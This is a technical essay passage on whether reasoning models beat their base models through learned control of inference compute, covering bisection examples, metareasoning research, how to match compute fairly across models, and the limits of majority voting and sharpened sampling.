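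If we can see each result before choosing the next test, we need only four tests. We begin with the first eight lines. If they are correct, the first error is in lines 9 to 16, and we test the first 12 lines next. If they aren't, we test the first four. Each result halves the number of possibilities, from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and then 1. This method, called bisection, takes 10 tests instead of 1,023 for a proof of 1,024 lines.

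The saving is the same if we count lines read instead of tests. Bisection reads 32 lines on average, and running all 15 tests reads 120, so the ratio is still 3.75.

When both methods use four tests, bisection always finds the first wrong line among the 16. Four tests chosen in advance only divide the lines into five groups, so if every line is equally likely to be the first wrong one, our best guess is right 5 times out of 16, or 31% of the time. Running those tests one after another wouldn't help, because no test would depend on an earlier result. Bisection needs serial computation, but its advantage comes from using each result to choose the next test.

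Choosing only when to stop gives part of this advantage. If we test the first line, then the first two lines, and so on, stopping at the first failure, we need 8.4 tests on average, a little over half of the 15. Choosing which test to run next, as bisection does, cuts that average roughly in half.

All of this assumes the tests are reliable. If each test is right only 90% of the time, bisection finds the correct line only 66% of the time, because one false result sends the search into the wrong part of the proof. A language model that checks its own work has the same problem, so good control is of limited use if the individual steps are poor.

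### What learning has to add

The bisection example shows that adaptive computation can be much better than a fixed procedure. But people wrote the bisection rule, with no need to train a model to discover it, so the example doesn't show whether learning adds anything further.

| Way of spending compute | What determines the next computation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed procedure | A plan made in advance | Draw 64 samples and return the commonest answer |
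| Hand-written adaptive rule | Earlier results, through a rule that people wrote | Draw up to 64 samples, but stop when one answer has 33 votes |
| Learned control | Earlier results, through a policy acquired in training | Write a trace whose next step, or end, depends on the trained network |

A majority vote over 64 samples can stop once one answer has 33 votes, because the remaining samples can't change the winner. If the model always gives the same answer, this rule saves 31 samples. It works with a base model that has had no reasoning training. For learned control to explain the gains, it has to beat good stopping rules like this one as well as fixed procedures.

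Game-playing programs provide early evidence for adaptivity. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) mentions the chess match in which the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5. Deep Blue evaluated 200 million positions per second and Kasparov about three. Kasparov must have chosen his positions very well, but he may also have judged each one better, so the match doesn't show how much his choice of positions helped.

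An experiment with the board game Othello removed that difference. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) described a program that chose each search step by its estimated value. It soundly beat a program using alpha-beta search, a standard method that explores moves to a set depth and skips those that can't affect the result. Both programs evaluated positions in the same way, and the winner examined significantly fewer of them. Russell and Wefald derived the winner's rule for choosing steps themselves, so the result supports adaptivity but doesn't show that learning is necessary.

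A very simple rule can capture most of the benefit of adaptive control. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives an example from queueing theory, where joining the shorter of two randomly chosen queues greatly reduces the longest expected delay compared with joining one at random. Choosing among three or more adds much less. If reasoning works the same way, a simple adaptive rule could bring a base model close to a reasoning model.

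Learning can improve on the rule when problems have regularities that the rule doesn't use. Suppose that half of all 16-line proofs first go wrong at line 12 and that the other errors are spread evenly over the remaining lines. We could test the first 11 lines and, if they are correct, the first 12, then bisect whatever possibilities remain after either test. This takes 3.2 tests on average instead of four. Someone who knew about line 12 could write this procedure by hand, but a policy trained on many proofs could discover the regularity itself, along with others too numerous or too subtle to write down.

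Callaway and colleagues compared a learned policy with a hand-written rule on a problem small enough to solve exactly. A program could collect up to 29 pieces of evidence before predicting which of two outcomes would occur. It scored 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for an incorrect one, with a deduction for each piece of evidence. The hand-written rule was the myopic policy, which looks one computation ahead. The learned policy estimated the value of another computation from three quantities, using weights set by training: the benefit of one more piece of evidence, the benefit of perfect information, and the deduction.

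The learned policy did 20.3% better than the myopic policy on average, across the penalties for gathering evidence at which more than one piece was worth collecting. It was never more than 5.2% worse than the optimal policy. But the myopic policy is a weak baseline because it is known to stop too early, and a better hand-written rule might have matched the learned policy. Callaway and colleagues also chose the three quantities themselves, so training had only a few weights to set. A reasoning model has to learn a far more complicated policy from rewards for its final answers.

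If the myopic policy does worse because it stops too early, then the learned policy does better partly because it computes more, and that part of the gain fits either explanation. Only a comparison at an equal budget would show whether the learned policy also uses each computation better.

*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) encounters the same problem with current models. It adds an explicit agent that decides what work to do next, and reports improvements in every matched comparison at its main budgets, across four benchmarks and three frontier models. But this agent also used more of its budget, so the improvements may come partly from extra compute.

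### The cost of learning to choose

Gwern's proof compares the best agent with the best tool, but training doesn't necessarily find the best agent. A larger set of possible policies contains better ones but also many worse ones. With limited training, a model could learn to repeat itself or abandon promising attempts, and do worse than a majority vote. Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build and can need much more compute to train, but he expects their advantage over tools to grow as hardware and datasets improve.

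Finding the best computation can also be harder than solving the original problem. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, prove hardness results for three settings that they expect most real metareasoning systems to include. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, point out that deciding which computation to do also takes time. An agent that worked out the ideal plan for every question could spend more time planning than the plan saved.

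Russell and Subramanian propose optimizing the program over all the questions it will face rather than each deliberation separately. They call a program bounded-optimal if it does as well as any program could on the same machine in the same environment. Such a program doesn't need to find the best computation every time, because a quick approximate choice can be better overall than a perfect choice that takes too long.

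Reasoning models fit this approach well. Developers do the reinforcement learning once, and every later use can benefit from it. If the training takes $L$ units of compute and saves an average of $d$ units per question at the same accuracy, the savings equal the training compute after $L/d$ questions. Choosing the next step also takes little extra compute at inference, because the network has to run for every token anyway. The hardness results don't rule this out, since they concern general problems and a useful policy only needs to be better than the alternatives on the questions people ask.

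This reply explains how learned control could be worth the compute it uses. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning finds a good policy, especially when GRPO gives every token in a trace the same credit. Experiments are needed to test whether trained models choose better steps and stop at sensible points.

### Does static prediction do the heavy lifting?

The computer scientist Boaz Barak raised a different objection in an online discussion of Gwern's essay. He accepted that developers would build useful agents, but argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict static data, which is hard to beat as a way of turning compute into intelligence. A model can't take trillions of training steps if it has to act and wait for a reward each time.

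Barak's example was GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that predates reasoning models. He called it an "intelligence forklift", a next-token predictor that used 99.9% of the training compute, with a light adapter that turned it into a chatbot. On this view, pre-training supplies nearly all of a reasoning model's ability, though reinforcement learning may give the model its final form.

However, a small share of the training compute can produce a large share of an improvement. The dispute is about why a reasoning model does better than its base model, and both have had the same pre-training. The agency explanation is about that difference, while Barak's argument mainly explains why the base model is already good.

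The two views are compatible. Pre-training could teach a model how to do algebra and check a calculation, and reinforcement learning could teach it when to do each. Hanna and Corrado's theorem describes a similar case, in which thinking helps because the agent is already capable of better behaviour than it shows by default.

But Barak's view leaves room for a stronger objection, that pre-training may supply much of the control as well. Base models train on text in which people check their work, notice mistakes and try another approach. DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote reflective phrases before any reinforcement learning. If a base model already chooses its steps well and only needs a prompt that encourages it to continue, reinforcement learning may add little beyond longer traces. The policy would still be learned, but reasoning training wouldn't be its main source. In that case, the base model's score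 should rise steeply when it has a comparable budget and a sensible way to use it.

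## What a compute-matched comparison must hold equal

To find the missing score, the base model's accuracy on a long budget, researchers need a compute-matched comparison. This gives the base model and the reasoning model the same inference budget by a stated measure of compute. The choice of measure can change which model scores higher, and even with a good measure, the comparison can overstate or understate the benefit of reasoning training in several ways.

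### Tokens, operations, time and money

Most studies count tokens, but tokens are a poor unit for comparing model families because each family splits text differently. *Switchcraft* (2026) reports that one small Qwen model splits the same prompts into about twice as many tokens as the GPT models do.

Even within one model, equal numbers of tokens can take different amounts of arithmetic. The rule of thumb of $2N$ operations per token leaves out most of the cost of attention, the part of the network that relates each new token to all the earlier ones. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) adds it. For a token with $L$ tokens before it, the count is

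$$f(L) = 2N + 4\,n_{\text{layers}}\,n_{\text{heads}}\,d_{\text{head}}\,L,$$

where each of the network's layers has $n_{\text{heads}}$ attention heads that work on lists of $d_{\text{head}}$ numbers. Over a trace of $T$ tokens, this adds up to about

$$2NT + 2\,n_{\text{layers}}\,n_{\text{heads}}\,d_{\text{head}}\,T^2.$$

The first term depends only on the total number of tokens, so it is the same for one trace of 32,000 tokens as for 32 traces of 1,000. The second term grows with the square of each trace's length, so the long trace uses 32 times as much attention compute as the 32 short traces combined.

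How much this matters depends on the model. For a model with 8 billion parameters, 36 layers and 32 heads of size 128, the first term is 512 trillion operations for both options. Attention adds 302 trillion for the long trace and 9 trillion for the short ones, so the long trace takes about 1.6 times as much arithmetic in total.

Reading from memory widens the gap. The chip stores lists of numbers called keys and values for every earlier token, and reads them all back each time the model writes a new one. In *Kinetics*, Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025) convert this reading into arithmetic by counting the operations the chip could have done in the meantime. They leave out reading the weights, because a busy server reads those once for many requests, whereas every trace has its own keys and values. They estimate that, by this measure, attention takes 10 to 1,000 times as much compute as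 the rest of the network once a trace is longer than 4,096 tokens.

*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives a formula for the amount of data. The table applies the formula to the same example model, assuming eight sets of keys and values per layer and a chip that does 500 operations in the time it takes to read one stored number.

| Measure | One trace of 32,000 tokens | 32 traces of 1,000 tokens | Ratio |
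|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 32,000 | 32,000 | 1 |
| Arithmetic (trillion operations) | 814 | 521 | 1.6 |
| Arithmetic plus memory reads (trillion operations) | 19,700 | 1,110 | 18 |
| Steps that must happen in sequence | 32,000 | 1,000 | 32 |

Suppose a reasoning model writes the long trace and its base model answers by vote over short ones. The base model gets 32 votes if the two use equal tokens, 50 if they use equal arithmetic, and about 570 if memory is counted as well. Matching by tokens therefore favours the reasoning model.

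The last row of the table roughly determines how long a user waits. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, measured 22.7 tokens per second for s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. At that speed, 32,000 tokens take over 23 minutes and 1,000 take 44 seconds. Running 16 traces in parallel took almost no longer than running one, because a lightly loaded chip spends most of its time reading the model's weights, and it can use each read for all the traces. On MATH-500, a 500-problem version of the MATH benchmark, a single long trace matched the accuracy of majority voting with about a ninth of the tokens, but voting was 1.6 times faster.

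Comparing models at equal spending gives yet another ranking. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) lists prices per million output tokens for September 2026, which range from $0.50 for Grok-4.1-Fast to $168 for GPT-5.2 Pro. OpenAI charged $60 for o1, $10 for GPT-4o and $8 for o3, so the same money would buy six times as many tokens from GPT-4o as from o1, but only four-fifths as many as from o3. A model with a lower list price can still cost more to use. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that the order of actual costs was the reverse of the order of list prices in about a third of 336 comparisons, partly because models differ in how much reasoning they generate.

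Time and price matter to users, but they depend on the hardware, the load and the seller's margin. The number of arithmetic operations is a better measure for explaining where a gain comes from, though memory use is worth reporting too when the traces differ greatly in length. Token counts are good enough when two models have the same architecture and produce traces of similar length.

The count also has to include everything a procedure does. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping* tests a rule that interrupts a trace to ask for a provisional answer, and the interruptions added arithmetic equal to 43% to 83% of the original trace's. Other methods adjust the model's weights while it works on a question, and a count of output tokens would miss that compute. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) therefore measures compute in arithmetic operations when it compares such a method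 with majority voting. Voting scored lower even with 1.5 times as much arithmetic, and its score hardly changed as the number of votes grew.

### Limits that cut off the answer

A token limit can stop a reasoning model before it answers. *The Coupling Tax* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, an open model that can answer with or without thinking, on 1,319 grade-school math problems. With a limit of 256 tokens, the model scored 87.5% without thinking and 18.0% with thinking. The limit cut off 98.6% of the thinking traces.

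If $F$ is the share of traces that finish within the limit, accuracy with thinking is

$$A = F\,\alpha_{\text{finished}} + (1-F)\,\alpha_{\text{cut}},$$

where the two $\alpha$ terms are the accuracies of finished and cut-off traces. At a limit of 512 tokens, 37.4% of traces finished and 99.0% of those were right, while the cut-off traces were right 31.8% of the time. That gives the observed 56.9%, compared with 93.1% without thinking. A longer limit wouldn't necessarily bring every problem to 99.0%, because the traces that finish early are probably the ones on easy problems.

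Thinking mode matched non-thinking mode only when the limit reached 2,048 tokens, where it used an average of 744 tokens compared with 153. On MATH-500, which has harder problems, thinking mode still scored lower at that limit, with 54.8% against 68.4%. Larger models can lose more accuracy when thinking under a token limit because they write longer traces. Qwen3.5-27B scored 95.5% without thinking and 18.4% with thinking at a limit of 512 tokens.

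These results are useful to someone who has to run a model under a tight limit. They are weak evidence about the quality of the reasoning, because the model had no information about the limit the sampling program imposed and so could not plan for it. A fairer test would reserve some tokens for the answer. Nie and colleagues tried this by passing unfinished traces to a second run that only had to give an answer. On MATH-500, with a thinking limit of 4,096 tokens, their procedure scored 74.0%, compared with 71.0% for ordinary thinking. Testing at several limits, and reporting how many traces each one cut off, would show whether a gap comes from truncation.

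The opposite mistake is to match limits that one model doesn't use. A base model that stops after 700 tokens gets no extra compute from a 32,000-token limit. Equal effort settings don't guarantee equal compute either. Moon called Claude Sonnet 5 ten times on each of 30 AIME problems, five times with effort set to high and five times with effort left at the default, which was also documented as high. The calls with the explicit setting cost 15% more on average, with no detectable difference in accuracy. Costs varied far more among calls with identical settings, and the most expensive call at the default setting cost 13 times as much as the median one.

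Researchers should match the average compute that the systems actually use across all the questions. If every question had to take the same amount, a reasoning model couldn't use fewer tokens on easy problems and more on hard ones, which is part of why it does better according to the agency explanation. A hand-written rule can also move tokens between questions, so matching the average doesn't unfairly favour the reasoning model.

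### Gains near the ceiling

A model that already scores 95% can gain at most 5 points. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, took eight samples per problem from four reasoning and four non-reasoning models, counting the two modes of each Qwen3 model separately. On MATH-500, majority voting raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 points for the non-reasoning models and 1.1 for the reasoning models. Because high starting accuracy limits the possible gain, this difference may not mean that voting helps non-reasoning models three times as much.

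But the non-reasoning models had about 14 points left to gain, and the reasoning models only about 4. If $A_1$ is the accuracy of one sample and $A_8$ that of a vote over eight, the share of the available gain is

$$\frac{A_8 - A_1}{1 - A_1}.$$

The non-reasoning models captured 0.249 of the available gain and the reasoning models 0.250. The shares differed on the other four benchmarks, where the non-reasoning models captured 0.091 and the reasoning models 0.163.

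Althoubi found two opposing effects behind these averages. When a Qwen3 model uses thinking, its wrong answers match more often, which makes them harder to outvote. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, two wrong answers to the same problem matched 51% of the time with thinking and 38% without. But thinking also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average across both Qwen3 models and all five benchmarks.

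Dividing by the available gain isn't a complete solution, because the problems that a strong model still gets wrong are probably harder. A quarter of its last 4 points may be worth more than a quarter of another model's 14. It is safer to choose a benchmark on which both models score well away from 0% and 100%, and to report the scores along with the gains. Althoubi's comparison also gives each model eight samples rather than equal compute, and samples with thinking are usually much longer.

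### Models with the same starting point

Commercial reasoning models often differ from their non-reasoning rivals in training data, size, tokenizer and post-training at once. As Althoubi points out, we therefore can't attribute a performance gap between them to reasoning in particular. Ord's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, depend on his guess about its base model.

Both Althoubi and Nie et al. avoid this problem by switching thinking on and off in one set of weights. The switch has to work, however. Althoubi mentions a researcher who found that the provider of a hosted model accepted the setting but ignored it.

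Even when the switch between thinking and non-thinking modes works, it measures only what the trace adds to a trained model. Both modes use weights that have been through reasoning training, and the model may keep some of the benefits of that training when it answers without thinking. To measure the effect of training, researchers need to compare weights from before and after reinforcement learning, as with DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero.

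Reinforcement learning also teaches a model to put its answer where the checking program looks for it. Even with compute matched, a base model may lose points simply for failing to do so, a difference that isn't of interest here. A few worked examples in the prompt, or brief training on the format alone, would remove much of this difference.

### A rival trained for voting

A reasoning model is trained to spend its inference budget on one long trace, but a base model that uses voting over sampled answers hasn't been trained for that procedure. If the reasoning model scores higher, the reason might be that its training suited its procedure, and a model trained for voting might have done as well.

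Ordinary training isn't ideal for voting. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 35% and no wrong answer has more than 10%. A vote over many samples will almost always pick the right answer, so raising 35% to 90% makes each sample much more likely to be correct but hardly changes the result of the vote. Training would help the vote more on questions where the right answer is about as likely as the most common wrong one.

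Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, build this into the training. Let $p$ be the probability that one sample is right and $\tilde p$ the probability that the whole procedure succeeds. In reinforcement learning, they multiply the training signal from each sample by $d\tilde p/dp$, which is how much the procedure gains from a small rise in $p$. For pass@N, $\tilde p = 1-(1-p)^N$, so the multiplier is

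$$\frac{d\tilde p}{dp} = N(1-p)^{N-1}.$$

With 16 samples, this multiplier is 7.4 for a question at $p = 0.05$ and 0.0005 at $p = 0.5$, so training concentrates on questions the model rarely gets right. For majority voting, the multiplier is largest near the point where the right answer has just enough votes to win.

The experiments used Mistral-7B, a small open model, and the MATH benchmark. With supervised training on worked solutions, a vote over 16 samples scored 25.9% using the method, compared with 23.6% after standard training. With reinforcement learning, the scores were 23.0% and 19.2%. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the evidence for either gain is weak. The 23.0% also came from a model trained for votes over four samples, and the one trained for eight reached only 20.9%. The gain in pass@64 is clearer, from 59.8% to 67.6%, although accuracy on a single sample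 fell from 15.8% to 13.5%.

A model trained for voting doesn't learn to control its inference budget, because its samples still can't respond to one another, so it is a useful baseline. If two copies of a base model train on the same problems with the same training compute, one for voting and the other for a single long trace, any gap between them would have to come from how they use the inference budget. Mistral-7B is far smaller than R1, and its reinforcement learning lasted only one pass through the data, so it is unclear how well a model trained for voting would perform at R1's scale.

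The same experiment suggests that the measure of compute matters most when extra samples raise the score substantially. After standard supervised training on worked solutions, increasing the vote from 16 samples to 64 raised the score by only 0.3 points, so a fourfold error in the budget would hardly have affected the result. In the separate pass@k experiment, the same increase raised the standard model's score from 46.3% to 59.8%.

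### The program around the model

In multi-step tasks, the harness determines what the model can read at each step. GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with the harness that uses OpenAI's context management, while the cost of the run fell from $26,098 to $18,817. ARC Prize found that, on games both harnesses solved, at matching effort levels, this harness used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast.

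OpenAI had already described the cause for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness discarded the model's earlier reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again at every move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarizing old messages raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

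Progress between models can look larger than it was when they are tested in different harnesses. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though the two scores came from different harnesses.

Using one harness for both models removes this problem but can put one model at a disadvantage. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so a harness that discards that reasoning handicaps them against a model that never relied on it. It is best to run both models with both harnesses. If the reasoning model wins only when it can reread its earlier reasoning, the gain depends on memory as well as the policy.

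Prompt wording and default settings cause smaller versions of the same problem in single-question tests. Moon found that leaving out the effort setting gives medium effort on the GPT-5.6 models and, according to the documentation, high effort on Claude Sonnet 5, so identical requests can lead to different amounts of thinking.

### The arms of a discriminating experiment

An experiment that separates the two explanations needs at least four arms, all with the same average budget. Three use the base model, and the fourth uses the reasoning model trained from it.

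| Arm | Example | Compute explanation predicts | Agency explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed parallel | Majority voting over many short traces | Close to the reasoning model, unless serial depth matters | Well below the reasoning model |
| Fixed serial | One long trace of a length set in advance | Close to the reasoning model, even if serial depth matters | Below the reasoning model, because many of the extra steps are wasted |
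| Hand-written adaptive | Voting that stops when the result is clear | Little better than the best fixed arm | Better than the fixed arms, but below the reasoning model |
| Learned control | The reasoning model's own trace | No clear lead over the best of the other arms | A clear lead over all the other arms |

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes budget forcing, a method that could serve as the fixed serial arm. If the model tries to stop thinking too soon, the program blocks the end marker and can add the word "Wait" to keep it going. When the trace reaches its maximum length, the program ends the thinking and asks for an answer. Applied to a reasoning model, budget forcing removes only the choice of when to stop, because the trained policy still chooses every reasoning step. It tests serial depth more cleanly on the base model, though even a base model has learned some control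 from pre-training.

The hand-written arm could use one of several rules. *Dual-Dimensional Consistency* (2026) uses Adaptive-Consistency, which adjusts the number of samples as the answers come in. In Nie and colleagues' procedure, the model first tries to answer without thinking, in at most 256 tokens, and thinks only if it runs out of space. This scored 90.9% on the grade-school problems with an average of about 288 tokens, but the same model without thinking scored 93.1% with 152 tokens when the limit was fixed at 512. An adaptive rule can thus do worse than a simple fixed procedure, so if a reasoning model beats only a poor rule, that is weak evidence in its favor.

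Comparisons must also take care to distinguish hand-written control from learned control. Huang, Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute*, choose the method and the amount of compute for each question, and report better results than with any one method used throughout. If a trained predictor makes these choices, the system's control over its budget is learned, even when the model writing the answers has had no reasoning training.

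The reasoning model should also run the fixed procedures, to show whether it benefits from its own choices or just produces better samples. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) uses part of this design, comparing 16 parallel runs with one serial run at an equal total of 256,000 tokens, both before and after training. The experiment should also include the model trained for voting, because if the reasoning model beats only models without extra training, its lead might come from that training.

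If the hand-written arm matched the reasoning model, adaptive computation would be valuable but learning it would be unnecessary. If the fixed serial arm matched the reasoning model while the fixed parallel arm fell behind, serial depth would be the better explanation. Detecting small gaps between arms requires many problems. At 70% accuracy, the standard error of a score is about 8 points on the 30 problems of one year's AIME and 2 points on 500 problems. Sampling each AIME problem many times reduces the noise from variation in the model's answers, but it doesn't make the 30 problems more representative.

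## Whether extra samples from a model without reasoning training catch up

The simplest way to give a base model more inference compute is to draw more samples and take a majority vote. But accuracy eventually levels off as samples are added, and on some problems it falls.

### The limit of voting

More votes give a better estimate of which answer the model produces most often. They don't change what that answer is. Consider three problems:

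| Problem | Chance that one sample is right | Commonest wrong answer | Vote over very many samples | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | At most 40% | Right | 100.0% |
| Second | 35% | 10% | Right | 99.9% |
| Third | 20% | 50% | Wrong | 97.2% |
| Average | 38% | | 67% | 99.0% |

As the number of samples grows, the vote's score approaches 67%, while pass@k approaches 100% because each sample has some chance of being right on every problem. On the third problem, voting lowers accuracy from 20% with one sample to less than 1% with 64, because the common wrong answer nearly always gets more votes than the right one.

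Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, prove the general result. Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the chance that the model answers $y$ to problem $x$, added up over all the traces that end in $y$. For $m$ problems with right answers $y_1,\dots,y_m$, the accuracy of a vote over $n$ samples tends to

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\text{acc}_n = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\Big[\,y_i = \arg\max_y \pi(y \mid x_i)\Big].$$

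The bracket equals 1 when the model's most common answer is right and 0 otherwise, so the limit is the share of problems on which that answer is right. Wu and colleagues also prove that the expected accuracy approaches this limit exponentially fast. That fits the Mistral-7B experiment, where going from 16 votes to 64 added only 0.3 points.

Weighted voting, which counts each sample in proportion to a trained reward model's score, can change the limit that voting approaches. On the third problem, suppose the reward model gives right solutions an average score of 0.9 and solutions with the common wrong answer 0.3. The right answer then gets an average weight of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 per sample and the wrong one gets 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the right answer wins with enough samples. To overturn this vote, the reward model must score right solutions more than 2.5 times as high as the wrong ones on average,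 and it needs training and compute of its own.

If a reasoning model's accuracy is above its base model's voting limit, then on some problems the reasoning model's most common answer is right and the base model's is wrong. More votes from the base model therefore can't replace the training. This doesn't yet show that learned control is responsible, because $\pi$ depends on how the model writes its traces. If the base model wrote much longer traces, its most common answers could change, and so could its voting limit.

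### A gain without any reasoning

Reinforcement learning can change the answer a model is most likely to give, even when the model does no reasoning. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions without a chain of thought. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers removed every test question that asked for a fact in the training set, so the models couldn't score higher by memorizing answers.

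On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, training raised accuracy from 30.2% to 46.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and by about 13 to 14 points for the other two models. Voting over 32 samples from the models before this training gave only marginal gains. Asking them to reason step by step helped more, but not consistently, and still improved accuracy much less than training did. No method helped much on SimpleQA, a harder set on which the models started at around 4 or 5%.

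The training produced this gain by making right answers more probable. Neither extra inference compute nor learned control explains it, because the trained model writes no more than before and has no reasoning steps to choose between. Reasoning models presumably get some of the same benefit, so learned control can't account for the whole gap between a reasoning model and its base model at equal compute. Part of what Ord calls the RL boost may come from this benefit.

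### The reasoning floor

In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested how much large inference budgets improve models without reasoning training. They used five general-purpose models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, and drew 256 samples per question for majority voting. They also tried best-of-n selection, repeated revision and several more elaborate methods, with the same model writing and judging the answers. The benchmarks included MATH-500, AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond.

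The general-purpose models stayed below the reasoning models even at 256 samples. Wang and colleagues call the plateau a "reasoning floor", meaning an upper limit on the general-purpose models' performance. These models were competitive only at very small budgets. Generating 256 samples probably took much more compute than one reasoning trace. R1 wrote about 12 times as many tokens per competition problem as GPT-4o did, and if a similar ratio holds here, the samples used about 20 times as many tokens as the trace.

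The most informative pair is Llama-3.3-70B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B. DeepSeek made the second by distillation, using supervised training to fit a Llama model to traces written by R1. Most of the other reasoning models in the study are also R1 distillations, except QwQ-32B-Preview and, in some experiments, R1 itself. Wang and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with the difference, but this goes beyond most of their data, which shows that a model can gain the advantage by imitation.

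This is compatible with the agency explanation, since a policy copied from R1 is still acquired in training. But R1 is much larger than the models trained on its traces, and those traces may have improved the smaller models' knowledge of mathematics as well as their habits of reasoning. The comparison can't separate these two effects.

I would also not infer much from the plateau itself, because Wu and colleagues' theorem predicts that voting will plateau with any model. Wang and colleagues write that general-purpose models can't get past the plateau with any amount of inference compute, but their evidence supports this only for the methods they tried. Those methods don't include trained scorers, which they accept might help non-reasoning models close more of the gap. They ran the methods that revise answers in sequence only once because of the cost, so those results are noisy.

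### Equal token budgets on puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, at equal token budgets. It used pass@k, which assumes a perfect checker that picks out any correct attempt. The non-thinking model gets more attempts for the same number of tokens.

Models with and without reasoning training scored about the same on MATH-500, but the reasoning models did better on AIME 2024 and led by more on AIME 2025. The gap may have grown because the problems got harder and required more real reasoning, or because problems from the older tests are more likely to be in the training data. Human contestants did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, which counts against the first explanation.

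Shojaee and colleagues tested models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could control. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which moving a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another takes at least $2^n-1$ moves. They took 25 samples per puzzle instance from each model and allowed up to 64,000 tokens. On easy puzzles, the models without thinking did as well as the thinking models or better, and used fewer tokens. The thinking models did better at medium difficulty, and at high difficulty the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero.

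The main objection concerns the hardest puzzles. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that the test confused failures of reasoning with limits on output, and that nobody had checked whether all the puzzles had solutions. The arithmetic supports the first point. At five tokens per move, a full solution for 14 disks takes about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 allowed. A model that knew the method would still fail to list every move, though it could write a short program that prints them. On the second point, one of the other puzzles, which asks the player to ferry pairs of people across a river, has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people.

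This undermines the claim that reasoning models collapse, but it mostly doesn't affect the results on medium-complexity puzzles, because their solutions are short enough to write out. The thinking models did better on those puzzles even though pass@k favors the non-thinking models by assuming a perfect checker. That assumption is realistic here, since a program can check a list of moves. Many short attempts were less effective than one long attempt on these puzzles. The reason could be serial depth as easily as learned control, because each move depends on the position that the earlier moves produced.

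### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

Voting uses only the final answers. A base model also assigns a probability to each trace it writes, and Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, use those probabilities to get better answers without further training. Earlier studies had suggested that reinforcement learning mostly "sharpens" the base model, making its likely traces even more likely. If reinforcement learning does only this, sharpening the base model directly should give the same gain.

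Let $p(x)$ be the base model's probability of generating a whole trace $x$. Karan and Du sample traces in proportion to $p(x)^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ greater than 1. At $\alpha = 4$, a trace that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

Sharpening whole traces in effect takes account of where each step leads, whereas lowering the temperature, the usual way to make a model favour likely tokens, sharpens each choice separately. Suppose that a trace can begin with step A or step B. Step A has one continuation, and the whole trace has probability 0.4. Step B has two, and each whole trace has probability 0.3. Ordinary sampling picks B 60% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 1/4 gives B a weight of $0.6^4$ and A a weight of $0.4^4$, so B is picked 84% of the time. Sharpening whole traces to the same degree gives B a weight of $0.3^4 + 0.3^4$ and A a weight of $0.4^4$,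 so A is picked 61% of the time, because it leads to the single most probable trace.

Nobody can list all possible traces, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution with a standard statistical procedure, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm:

1. The model writes a block of tokens.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program keeps either the new ending or the old one, by a rule that favours the more probable.
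4. After a set number of rewrites, the model goes on to the next block.

If the base model proposes the new endings by ordinary sampling, the chance of keeping one in step 3 works out as

$$\min\left\{1,\left(\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right\},$$

where $p_{\text{new}}$ and $p_{\text{old}}$ are the probabilities of the two endings given the text before them. The program always keeps a more probable ending. At $\alpha = 4$, it keeps one that is half as probable one time in eight. This makes the method a hand-written adaptive rule, since what the model continues from depends on earlier results.

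Karan and Du compared their sampler with GRPO training on three small models. The sampler nearly matched GRPO on MATH-500, which is similar to the GRPO training data, and could beat it on less similar tasks, such as the programming benchmark HumanEval. It used no checker, and its answers stayed more varied than those of the GRPO-trained models.

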